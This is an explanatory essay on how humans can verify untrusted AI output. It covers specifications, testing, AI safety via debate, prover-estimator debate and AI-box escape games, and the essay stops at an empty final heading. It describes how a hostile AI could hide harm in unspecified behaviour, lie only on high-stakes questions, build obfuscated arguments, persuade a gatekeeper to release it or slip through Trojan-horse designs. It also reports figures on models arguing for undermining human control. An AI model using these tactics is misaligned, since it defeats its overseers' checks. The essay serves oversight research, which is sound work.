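To apply the method to code, someone writes a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do. A proof then shows that the program meets the specification on every possible input. The difficulty is in saying what we want. A programmer who asks for a script that removes duplicate customer records might specify that no two records in the output are the same, but a script that deletes everything satisfies this. If he adds that every customer in the input must also appear in the output, he has to define when two records belong to the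 same customer. If he decides that a matching name and address are enough, the script can delete the record of a son who shares his father's name and address. And since the specification describes only the output file, a script that meets it could still send a copy of the database to an outside address.

A proof checker would correctly confirm that all of these scripts meet the specifications he wrote. He no longer needs to read every line to check the properties he specified, which helps when the code is long and the specification is short. But if he forgot to specify something, a hostile author can put the harm there. If he asks the AI to write the specification too, he must again judge text from an author he does not trust, although there may be much less of it. Proof checking is less help to the tenant who asks a chatbot for advice, because nobody has a formal definition of good advice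 about leaving a flat.

### What a sample of tests can miss

Most programmers test their code instead of proving it correct. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2<sup>64</sup> possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years, so programmers test a sample. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has only about a 5% chance (0.99<sup>300</sup>) of passing 300 randomly chosen tests. Passing all 300 is therefore good evidence that the program does not fail often on inputs like those in the sample.

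Passing a programmer's tests is very weak evidence against a program written to misbehave for one customer number. If whoever wrote the program knows which tests the programmer will run, it can pass all of them and fail on almost every other input. Training for approval can have a similar effect without any intent to deceive. A proof covers rare inputs as well as common ones.

Tests are still useful alongside a proof because they can reveal mistakes in the specification. If the programmer runs his approved script on a few hundred real records, he may notice that the son has disappeared.

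### Questioning an untrusted prover

A checker can sometimes learn more by asking questions than by reading a finished proof. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. After she has seen which ball is in which hand, he puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them to her again. If the colours differ, she can always tell whether he swapped them, but if they are the same, she has to guess, and her chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million. Repeating the test can therefore convince him that the colours differ, even though he can't see the difference and doesn't trust her. Computer scientists call this an *interactive proof*.

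They describe the power of such a method by the class of problems it can settle. *P* contains the problems a computer can solve reasonably fast, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. *NP* contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that fast. *PSPACE* contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir proved that a fast checker who tosses coins and questions a single untrusted prover can settle any problem in PSPACE.

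Shamir's method works by turning the problem into algebra. Nobody knows how to do that with the question of whether a contract is fair, so somebody has to judge it.

### Two AIs and a human judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a method that keeps a human as the judge. Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which gave the most true and useful information, and each AI tries to win. Neither has to defend a falsehood, since both may give the same answer. The proposal depends on the hope that in such a contest it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues thought this should be tested by experiment.

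*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. An author AI writes a large change to a program, and a reviewer AI looks for faults in it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value. The author traces the function step by step to show that it does not, and the reviewer disputes a single step, a call to an existing library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The human judge can settle the argument by looking up which version the company runs, without understanding the rest of the code.

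Irving and colleagues also show how a debate can settle a question that would take the judge far too long to answer alone. Suppose an AI called Alice claims that there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. The judge asks her how many there are in each half of the range. The true counts are 95 and 73, and since Alice's two figures have to add up to 170, at least one of them is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, points to a half she miscounted, and the judge asks her to do the same for that half. After about ten splits they reach a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For the numbers up to 2<sup>100</sup>, about a hundred splits would be enough.

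By analogy, a judge who answers questions alone is limited to P, and one who checks a single AI's answers can reach NP. In a debate with one statement each, Alice deserves to win if there is a statement *x* such that the judge *H* sides with her on the question *q* whatever reply *y* Bob gives:

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*).

Each extra statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect debaters and a fast judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. They did not expect real AI systems to solve all such problems.

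The judge also has little to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a calculation made up of *m* elementary steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob gives the location of one she got wrong. To check, the judge reads only the location, the result there and its two inputs. These total at most log<sub>2</sub>(*m*) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a calculation of about a million steps. More generally, for any problem that debate can efficiently settle, the number of bits the judge needs grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. This general result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

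In a debate, the mediator no longer has to search for the flaw, because Bob does it for her. An answerer gains little from knowing which lines she tends to skim if Bob reads them carefully. But the mediator still has to judge the last disputed point correctly, and Bob has to be trying to win. Irving and colleagues point out that a sufficiently strong AI might hack the debate software so that both sides win forever.

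They also had doubts about the judge. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. In a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, the judge might have to assess an inference full of words she does not know. An AI might also try to manipulate her directly. Irving and colleagues thought one short sentence was unlikely to be enough, so Bob would have time to point out the attempt.

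Irving has since written that systematic human errors can defeat the proposal regardless of the debate's rules. A debate is a quick way to find out what people would conclude if they examined the whole argument, so even a perfect debate will reproduce a mistake they would all make.

### Flaws that neither side can find

A different problem appeared when people played the debaters and judges. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that nobody could locate. It illustrates this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known not to be prime, although nobody has published its factors. Quick tests can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors.

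A dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime. He picks a number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. His opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but she can't tell which without knowing something about the factors. She guesses one, he splits that range in two, and she has to guess again. The debate will almost certainly end on a range that contains no factor, so the dishonest debater will win.

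Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that the judge might learn to disallow this trick. They worried more about the physics questions in their debates, where dishonest arguments looked much like honest ones. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and the judge checks 20 at random. She has a 2% chance of finding the error. Otherwise she sees 20 correct steps, just as she would if the argument were sound. She could reject every argument of this kind, but then she would also reject true conclusions that have no shorter justification.

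These *obfuscated arguments* are consistent with the PSPACE theorem because the theorem assumes that Bob can always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, with realistic limits on the debaters, we can essentially trust only claims that someone could verify with the honest debater's computing resources. This reduces the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to a class called *MA*, in which a fast checker who can toss coins reads one complete proof.

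*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, a 2024 conference paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, offered a partial answer. In its form of debate, the honest side can win with a reasonable number of steps even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. However, the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that a person could judge. For a large program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

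### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, does not require Bob to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each of them is true, including how they depend on one another.
3. Alice picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
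4. They repeat the process on that claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice earns rewards in each round for correctly predicting the direction of Bob's error. Suppose she defends a false claim by splitting it into ten smaller ones, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each of the ten a 90% chance of being true but says they are not all true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she repeats this in the next round, he is off by about 1 point. She earns very little, and she has not forced him to accept her false conclusion.

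Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average, an honest Bob can hold his own against a dishonest Alice with a comparable amount of computation, even when nobody can find the flaw in her argument. But the amount Bob needs rises steeply with the number of claims *q* in each round, because their bound includes a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, which is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. They also show only that a suitable Bob exists. Their proof constructs him using the true answers, so in practice developers would have to find him by training.

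An honest Alice has a harder time than before, because Bob can defeat a correct argument by expressing slight doubt about many of its parts. To be sure of winning, she needs a *stable* argument, meaning one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its parts are slightly wrong. If 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, someone would have to discredit two of the eight, a quarter of the favourable evidence, to remove the majority. By contrast, a mathematical proof with 1,000 essential steps fails if any one of them is wrong. Even if each step has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the proof could be certain to contain an error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might use Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs, for mathematical claims and keep prover-estimator debate for less exact ones.

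A July 2026 version of the paper corrects the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly. The corrected theorem still protects the judge from false arguments when stability fails, but the judge then rejects some true ones. Barnes had defined the original problem as telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, so a judge who rejects both has not solved it. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) post presenting the protocol, she praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

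The guarantee against a dishonest Alice also holds only on average over many questions. If she tells the truth on 999,999 questions in a million and lies on the one that would let her do serious harm, her expected reward hardly changes, so training would do little to discourage that lie.

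## Role-played AI-box games and what they show

In the AI-box game, a person only has to keep refusing to let an AI out, but unlike the judge of an AI debate, she has no second AI to point out its lies. Eliezer Yudkowsky devised the game in 2002, after people kept suggesting that programmers could seal a powerful AI in isolated hardware and talk to it through a single text channel. He thought that such an AI would persuade somebody to let it out. When they answered that no words could make them do that, he offered to test their claim by playing the AI himself.

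### The rules

Yudkowsky published detailed rules after the first two games, which he had played with nothing agreed in advance except secrecy and a minimum of two hours. One person plays the AI. The other is the *gatekeeper*, who has the power to release it. They talk only by text, and the AI player wins if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out. The other main rules are:

- The AI player may lie, threaten and manipulate inside the story, but may not offer or threaten anything in the real world. The one exception is a sum agreed beforehand, which the AI player pays if the gatekeeper holds out.
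- The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including bad logic, stepping out of character and flat refusal, but must keep talking until the time is up.
- The AI player decides how any test inside the story turns out. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can announce that here is one. If she asks for a week to think, the AI player can skip the story ahead by a week.
- One gatekeeper decides alone. She may quote advice from imaginary friends, but may not consult real ones or make the AI face a committee.
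- Neither player reveals anything afterwards except the outcome, unless both agree to.

Yudkowsky wanted the transcripts kept secret because he expected readers to say that the winning argument would never have worked on them, forgetting that the AI player might have tried a different one. He did not claim that the game was fair, and he thought it would also settle the question if one side had no chance of winning. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

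### Yudkowsky's five games

Yudkowsky's first gatekeeper, in March 2002, was Nathan Russell, who stood to receive $10 for keeping the AI in. David McFadzean played in July for $20. Both let the AI out. In his later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky recalls that McFadzean knew about the first release but did not think it proved anything, and still could not imagine what even a superhuman AI might say to change his mind.

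Other people then offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars to play. One offered him $5,000 if he could talk his way out, so the gatekeeper would now lose money by giving in. Yudkowsky thought these challengers were more curious than convinced, but the money tempted him. After checking that they could afford to lose it, he played three more games. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked the person he turned into when he began to lose.

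The gatekeeper who released Yudkowsky in the first of those three games later said he had planned to be indifferent to the money and had wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone who had a real reason outside the game to win. Yudkowsky has said almost nothing about his methods, except that he used no clever trick and did it "the hard way".

### Later players

LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference page on the forum where most of these games were announced, reports that Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games. He approached his gatekeepers himself, set no time limit, and won many games but not all. This account is second-hand and doesn't give the exact number of wins.

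The best-known later player used the name Tuxedage. He lost as the AI in January 2013 and came to believe that winning was much easier than most people assumed. In September he reported two wins, one as gatekeeper and one as the AI, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. As the AI he beat SoundLogic, an experienced player who Tuxedage says lost $40 by releasing him. Tuxedage had tightened the rules so that the gatekeeper could not look at Facebook during the game or type "k" after each message without reading it. He advised AI players to write a script in advance, keep up a fast pace and rely on emotional trickery.

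Tuxedage kept the log secret but let the gatekeeper from his previous game read it, who confirmed that the players had followed the rules. When another forum member asked SoundLogic whether he stood by his decision, he answered that after a fair bit of thought he did not. He described a phase of wanting to let the AI out that had lasted quite a while, rather than a momentary lapse.

Three weeks later Tuxedage reported losing two more games. At the end of 2013 he gave his record as three wins and three losses. That count seems to leave out his win as gatekeeper and include two more wins as the AI.

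Other AI players lost. *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection* (2022) reports how a player called Double worked out a new strategy but failed to get past a gatekeeper called DaemonicSigil. *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* describes two hours and twenty minutes with an anonymous gatekeeper who behaved like a government office. He said that proposed tests were illegal, or that he had to check with a colleague, and then came back with another question.

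*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is Datawitch's account of a game against a housemate called Ra. Datawitch at first brushed off Ra's challenge because winning seemed certain. They played from separate rooms with no money at stake. After about four hours, Datawitch, exhausted and hardly able to believe it, typed the words that released the AI. Both players kept the conversation secret.

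### A winning game that others can read

pinkgothic (2015), in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, published the log of a win, with the agreement of the gatekeeper, Tarwedge. Before they began, Tarwedge put pinkgothic's chance of winning at 0%. He gave a real oracle a 25% chance of getting past him and an 80% chance against the average person. pinkgothic also expected to lose, and had joined in mainly out of a fondness for text role-play, after furnishing a closet with a lamp and pillows to play from.

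Tarwedge led most of the session, asking the AI about ethics and refusing to discuss his own. The argument that seems to have beaten him began with the claim that isolation was cruel to a thinking being and would in time damage its ability to work. The AI argued that the developers could get around the damage by restoring it from a backup, but then it could not know whether they had already done so, perhaps many times. It pleaded with Tarwedge to say that this was the first run. He asked a few more questions and then let it out. Pinkgothic later understood him to mean that he had run out of arguments for keeping the AI confined, or could no longer return to them.

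Tarwedge released the AI after two hours and 32 minutes. pinkgothic had said at the start that the AI would lose after two and a half hours, but Tarwedge forgot to look at the clock. He now gave an oracle a 90% chance of getting past him.

A LessWrong member called pixie reviewed the game and counted it as a win. Pixie's one reservation was that the players had agreed that competent people had built the AI, which might have made Tarwedge more inclined to trust it. The two players reconstructed part of the log from memory because Tarwedge's computer restarted during the game.

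Some readers reacted as Yudkowsky had predicted. One wrote that he would never have done what Tarwedge did if he were worried about the AI's intentions, but he thought somebody would. pinkgothic accepted that the argument would not work on everyone, particularly not on people who judge actions purely by their consequences.

The table lists the games that can be traced to someone who played in them.

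| AI player | Gatekeeper | Money at stake | AI released? | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | $10 to gatekeeper for holding out | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | $20 to gatekeeper for holding out | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Yudkowsky | Unnamed | Thousands of dollars | Yes | *Shut up and do the impossible!* |
| Yudkowsky | Unnamed (two games) | Thousands of dollars | No, twice | *Shut up and do the impossible!* |
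| Tuxedage | Leotal, also called MixedNuts | Not stated | No | Tuxedage |
| Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | Not stated | No | Tuxedage |
| Tuxedage | SoundLogic | $40 lost by gatekeeper | Yes | Tuxedage |
| Tuxedage | Unnamed (two games) | Not stated | No, twice | Tuxedage |
| pinkgothic | Tarwedge | None mentioned | Yes, two minutes late | pinkgothic |
| Unnamed | Anonymous | Not stated | No | *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* |
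| Double | DaemonicSigil | Not stated | No | *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection* |
| Ra | Datawitch | None | Yes | Datawitch |

### What follows from a release

The AI got out in six of these fourteen games, but we can't use that result to estimate how often people give in. Yudkowsky won three of his five games, which would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95% even if his gatekeepers had been a random sample of the public. But at first he played only people who believed in AI boxes and could not imagine losing, and later he played people who were curious and could afford to risk thousands of dollars.

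People also choose which games to write about. A commenter on Datawitch's post who had won as gatekeeper suspected that other winning gatekeepers never bothered to report their wins, because everybody expects the gatekeeper to win. Tuxedage likewise wrote that gatekeepers should win by default and that any exception is a statistical anomaly.

The wins are better evidence on the narrower question of whether people can tell in advance that they are immune to persuasion. McFadzean, Tarwedge and Datawitch were all sure they could not lose, and all three lost to an ordinary person. If their reports are accurate, a gatekeeper's confidence is a poor predictor of whether they will win. Datawitch added that the AI player works under severe handicaps. A real guard might have to hold out through an eight-hour shift every day, against something much cleverer than the human player.

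What we can learn from these games about real guards depends on why the gatekeepers gave in, and secrecy makes that hard to find out. A gatekeeper might release the AI because it has persuaded him that release is right, because he is tired or curious, or because he wants other people to take the dangers of AI more seriously. The last motive worries critics most, since many of the players already cared about those dangers. Yudkowsky's ban on real-world inducements arguably forbids the AI player from appealing to this motive, but a gatekeeper could think of it unprompted. One critic of Datawitch's game proposed that a trusted outsider read each log and report only whether there was a bribe and whether the gatekeeper gave in for publicity. Tuxedage had a similar arrangement with his earlier gatekeeper.

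Publishing every log would also have a drawback. One player in Datawitch's game did not want many of their messages posted on LessWrong, and thought the conversation would have gone differently without privacy. A gatekeeper who knows that strangers will read the log has an extra reason not to let the AI out.

Small stakes raise a similar doubt. A commenter on *The hardcore AI box experiment* considered the game trivially easy for any gatekeeper who wanted to win. Another, under Datawitch's post, offered to back himself as gatekeeper at ten-to-one odds, risking between $10,000 and $100,000 of his own money. He predicted that nobody would accept, though any AI player with better than about a 9% chance of success should. Yudkowsky's two losses with thousands of dollars at stake are consistent with this view. The gatekeeper who did release him in a high-stakes game commented that he had tried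 not to care about the money, which also fits. But those are only three games, and the two gatekeepers who beat Yudkowsky may just have been stubborn.

Players in an AI-box game have less reason to hold out than a real guard, who would have far more than money to lose. In *Levels of superpersuasion*, a critic points out that Yudkowsky's gatekeepers knew they were talking to Yudkowsky and not guarding a superintelligence. Someone who believed that the release might destroy the world would presumably try harder. But players also have less reason to give in, as one side argued in the discussion *AI box role plays*. A player who wants to win can ignore everything in the story, even a cure for cancer, because no real patient will die. A real guard might open the box because she had come to believe that opening it would do more good than harm. There is no obvious way to tell which effect is larger.

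Studies in which language models do the persuading have not settled the question either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a set of controlled experiments with frontier models, suggests that models can now persuade better than people can, but its participants were not guarding a box. The research organisation FAR.AI has measured how often models agree to try to persuade. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* includes requests to argue for getting round established rules or safety procedures. In the follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 15–20% of requests to argue for conspiracies or for undermining human control, whereas earlier models had refused almost none. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request on any topic. These figures measure willingness to persuade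 and don't show how often the attempts would succeed.

### One gatekeeper or several

An organisation that took the danger seriously probably wouldn't leave one person alone with the AI for hours and let her decide by herself whether to release it. *Levels of superpersuasion* compares the game with prisons, which hold many people of human intelligence who badly want to leave but generally cannot talk their way out. Prisons, unlike the usual game, have more than one guard. In 2002 Yudkowsky listed several versions of the game that used a committee, but said that he had no time to try them and that anyone who wanted to would have to do so without his help.

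A committee can be harder to persuade than a single gatekeeper, depending on how many members must agree to release the AI. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of persuading any one gatekeeper, and each member of a five-person committee decides independently. If all five must agree, the AI's chance of release falls to 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or one in 100,000. If three votes are enough, it is a little under 1%. But if any member can open the box alone, the chance rises to 41%, the same as with five separate organisations. One of Yudkowsky's suggested versions has this weakness. Each member is able to free the AI alone but has the right to do so only together with the others, and the AI can talk to each of them in private. A committee therefore needs a mechanism that prevents release until enough members have approved it.

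A committee also offers less protection if its members share a weakness. Suppose the AI has a 5% chance of finding an argument that would convince every member. If it doesn't find one, it has about a 5% chance of convincing each member separately. A single gatekeeper still gives in about 10% of the time. Five who must all agree give in about 5% of the time, because the shared weakness gets the AI past all of them at once. Adding four people halves the risk, which is useful, but the risk would fall to one in 100,000 if each member's 10% chance of giving in were independent.

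LessWrong members have argued that a committee could be easier to beat than a single gatekeeper. The AI could win over the weakest member first and use that person to persuade the rest, since people who can resist a machine may give way to a colleague. It could also promise to reward whoever frees it first and punish the others, so that each member fears someone else will give in. Defenders of committees answer that the organisation should vet its members, have several present at every conversation, and replace anyone who starts to sound persuaded.

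The games tested only human persuaders. Against them, the case for requiring several gatekeepers to agree is strong, though nobody seems to have reported a proper trial. A more sweeping reply is that extra gatekeepers wouldn't matter against a far abler mind, which could predict a committee's reactions almost as easily as one person's. If the AI has a 99% chance of persuading each person, five people who must all agree would still release it 95% of the time. The calculation is right, but it assumes that almost anyone would give in, which is the claim the games were supposed to support.

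Time to reflect might help as much as extra people. pinkgothic thought Tarwedge would make a great gatekeeper in real life, where he could step away and consult others. SoundLogic changed his mind after thinking it over. If he had needed to confirm his decision a week later, the AI might well have stayed in its box, as long as it could not keep talking to him in the meantime. Under Yudkowsky's rules, a gatekeeper who asks for a week is simply told that a week has passed, so he gets no real time to reflect.

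### Harm without a release

The rules count a release only if the gatekeeper knows about it and intends it. She does not lose if the AI player tricks her into typing the words of release in answer to another question. She also does not lose if she accepts a blueprint for a machine, or grants a limited internet connection, that a real AI could use to escape. Yudkowsky excluded these cases because he wanted to test whether an AI could change a person's mind. He suggested a version in which the AI could also win with a Trojan horse (a gift with a hidden danger), and an outside judge would read the log to decide whether it had.

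In the frustrated AI player's game, the gatekeeper who behaved like a government office won because he never released the AI. By the end, however, he had given it access to the medical databases of 500 leading American hospitals and to round-the-clock video from people's phones. He had also released a swarm of AI-designed nanobots into the atmosphere, after his imaginary engineers had checked the design. The AI player remarked that this would amount to letting the AI out in real life, but did not count under Yudkowsky's rules.

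Commenters disagreed about whether a real AI could get a harmful design past its operators. One thought it would only need to include a small flaw, such as one that killed a useful kind of bacteria, because people are bad at foreseeing damage to ecosystems. Another replied that engineers have good tools for analysing programs and blueprints, and that needless complexity in a design would make them suspicious. The game cannot settle this disagreement, because the AI player dictates the result of every inspection. The gatekeeper has no proof checker, test data or second AI that she can rely on, so the game doesn't test how well those checks work.

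The gatekeeper also makes only one decision in the game, and she can win by refusing everything. A programmer who refuses every script gets no work done, so he has to accept most of what the AI writes. Being stubborn won't protect him from a harmful line that he skims past, or protect the tenant from a fee that the chatbot left out.

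## Experiments on how well people catch honest errors

A programmer who has to accept most of what an AI writes needs to pick out the parts to reject. Researchers have measured how well people do this, using mistakes that an AI made or that the experimenters planted. Many of the experiments concern *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, psychologists first described the bias in aviation and later found it in medicine.

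Automation bias takes two forms, which *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* calls errors of commission and omission. A doctor makes an error of commission if she prescribes a drug because the software recommends it, even though the patient's notes list an allergy to it. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks the allergy because no alert appeared. Heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure make both kinds of error more likely.

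The bias also occurs outside the laboratory. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, describes a study of electrocardiograms that computers had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and some patients received drugs they did not need.

### Doctors who received planted errors

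*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment conducted in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on using language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical resources. For half of the doctors, the recommendations were error-free. For the rest, they contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

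Assessors who did not know which group each doctor was in gave the first group an average score of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second group 73.3%. The first group chose the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases and the second in 76.1%, a difference of 18.3 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

These averages cover all six cases, although the two groups' advice differed in only three. If the errors did no harm in the other three, the adjusted loss on the cases with flawed advice was about 37 points. Some doctors may also never have seen the errors, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

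All the doctors had access to AI advice, so we can't tell whether the second group would have done better without it. They had also all taken the course, which did not make them immune but may still have helped.

The same team then tested a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average of judgements by three language models from different families. Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

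The benefit is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. The trial also tested the general accuracy figure and the coloured light together. The light may have helped mainly by showing doctors which recommendations to doubt, in effect giving them a second opinion from three other AIs.

### When the AI is usually right

Other experiments compared people's answers with and without an AI. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten of them and wrong about two. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it.

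Some participants also read a language model's explanation of the AI's prediction. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points on the photographs the AI got right and fell by 21.1 points on those it got wrong. Over 12 photographs, the average gain is

(10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 ≈ 7.7 points.

The gain would have disappeared if people had reacted the same way to an AI that was wrong about 39% of the photographs. So these participants did better because the AI was usually right, and their improvement does not show that they were skilled at filtering its errors. People who saw only the AI's prediction, with no explanation, gained 8.6 points when it was right and lost 14.6 when it was wrong.

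Dermatology doctors were more selective. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 of them, from 21 countries, 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then could revise their answers after seeing an AI's answer and the sources it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

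The errors in this study were the AI's own. When the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases (about 35%). The sources the AI cited seem to have made a large difference. Doctors who thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer abandoned their own in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. However, the doctors judged the support themselves, and a doctor who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, so the study doesn't establish how much of the difference the sources caused.

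### Programmers who judged a model's code

If a programmer asks an AI to write the specification as well as the program, the programmer has to judge whether the specification is right. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested this skill with 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers. Participants saw short functions, each with an *assertion*, a line of code that raises an error if the result fails to meet a stated condition. Language models had written the assertions, and about half contained accidental logical mistakes. Participants assumed that the function was correct and decided whether the assertion described it accurately. They spent a little over two minutes on each question.

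They recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, and wrongly approved the other 51%. They rated their confidence at around four out of five whether they were right or wrong.

One function returned the items common to two lists, without duplicates. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right result is a single 1, but the faulty assertion required two. Only 10% of the programmers who saw the faulty assertion spotted the mistake, although 92% of those who saw the correct version approved it.

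Suppose programmers with the same success rates reviewed 100 assertions, ten of them wrong. They would approve about 67 of the 90 correct ones and five of the ten wrong ones. The share of wrong assertions would fall only from 10% to about 7% among those approved, and the programmers would reject about 23 correct ones. A programmer at work would probably do better by running the code, because an assertion that rejects correct results will raise an error when run on the right input.

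Kaufman and Murali's team also asked ten other programmers to think aloud. When they judged an assertion to be wrong, they often worked through a counterexample, but usually to confirm a suspicion they already had. Some mistakes may be hard to find because readers have little reason to search for a counterexample when an assertion looks right at first.

Errors of omission also occur in code review. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), researchers planted faults in programs and gave some developers an automatically written review before they wrote their own. These developers found barely any planted faults that the automated review had not already listed, and no more in total than developers who reviewed the code fully manually. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes what seems to be the same experiment, and adds that the automated reviews helped people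 find additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

### What helps people catch errors

None of these experiments exactly repeats another, but wrong advice lowered accuracy in most of the groups tested. Experience also helped in several studies of medical images. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

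*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, found much smaller losses in accuracy than the mammogram study did. Incorrect AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points across all participants and by 9.6 among students. The difference between the studies suggests that we should not treat any of these figures as a general rate of human error.

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors and reported that wrong AI advice did not harm experienced ones. These doctors had the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph. Their first diagnosis, made without the AI, was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could change few right answers to wrong ones. But experience probably did help, because Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that medical students doing the same task deferred to wrong advice more often than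 the experienced doctors did. Among Kaufman and Murali's programmers, by contrast, neither general experience nor practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy.

Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer seems to help too. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, both lay people and doctors did worse on cases the AI got wrong if they saw its suggestion first. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports a suggestion to make users commit to a diagnosis before the AI gives its own. The benefit may not show up in average accuracy. *AI Consilium* (2026) mentions a randomised trial in which AI advice improved diagnosis whether it came as a first or a second opinion. An AI that is usually right can raise the average in either order, even if people catch fewer of its mistakes in one of them.

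Explanations have not reliably helped people catch errors. Xu and colleagues found that explanations made lay people follow wrong predictions more often, and *AI Consilium* cites another experiment in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased advice. Kaufman and Murali found that plain-language comments did not make programmers more accurate overall. When comments left out part of what an assertion required, programmers were more confident than they were with no comments, and less accurate than they were with complete ones.

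The evidence on whether taking more time helps people catch errors is mixed. Programmers who correctly rejected a faulty assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who wrongly approved one took 97. The extra time may have helped, or people may have slowed down once they noticed something odd. Complete comments made programmers take longer without making them more accurate, so extra time seems to help only if people spend it checking the right things.

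### Errors that become rare

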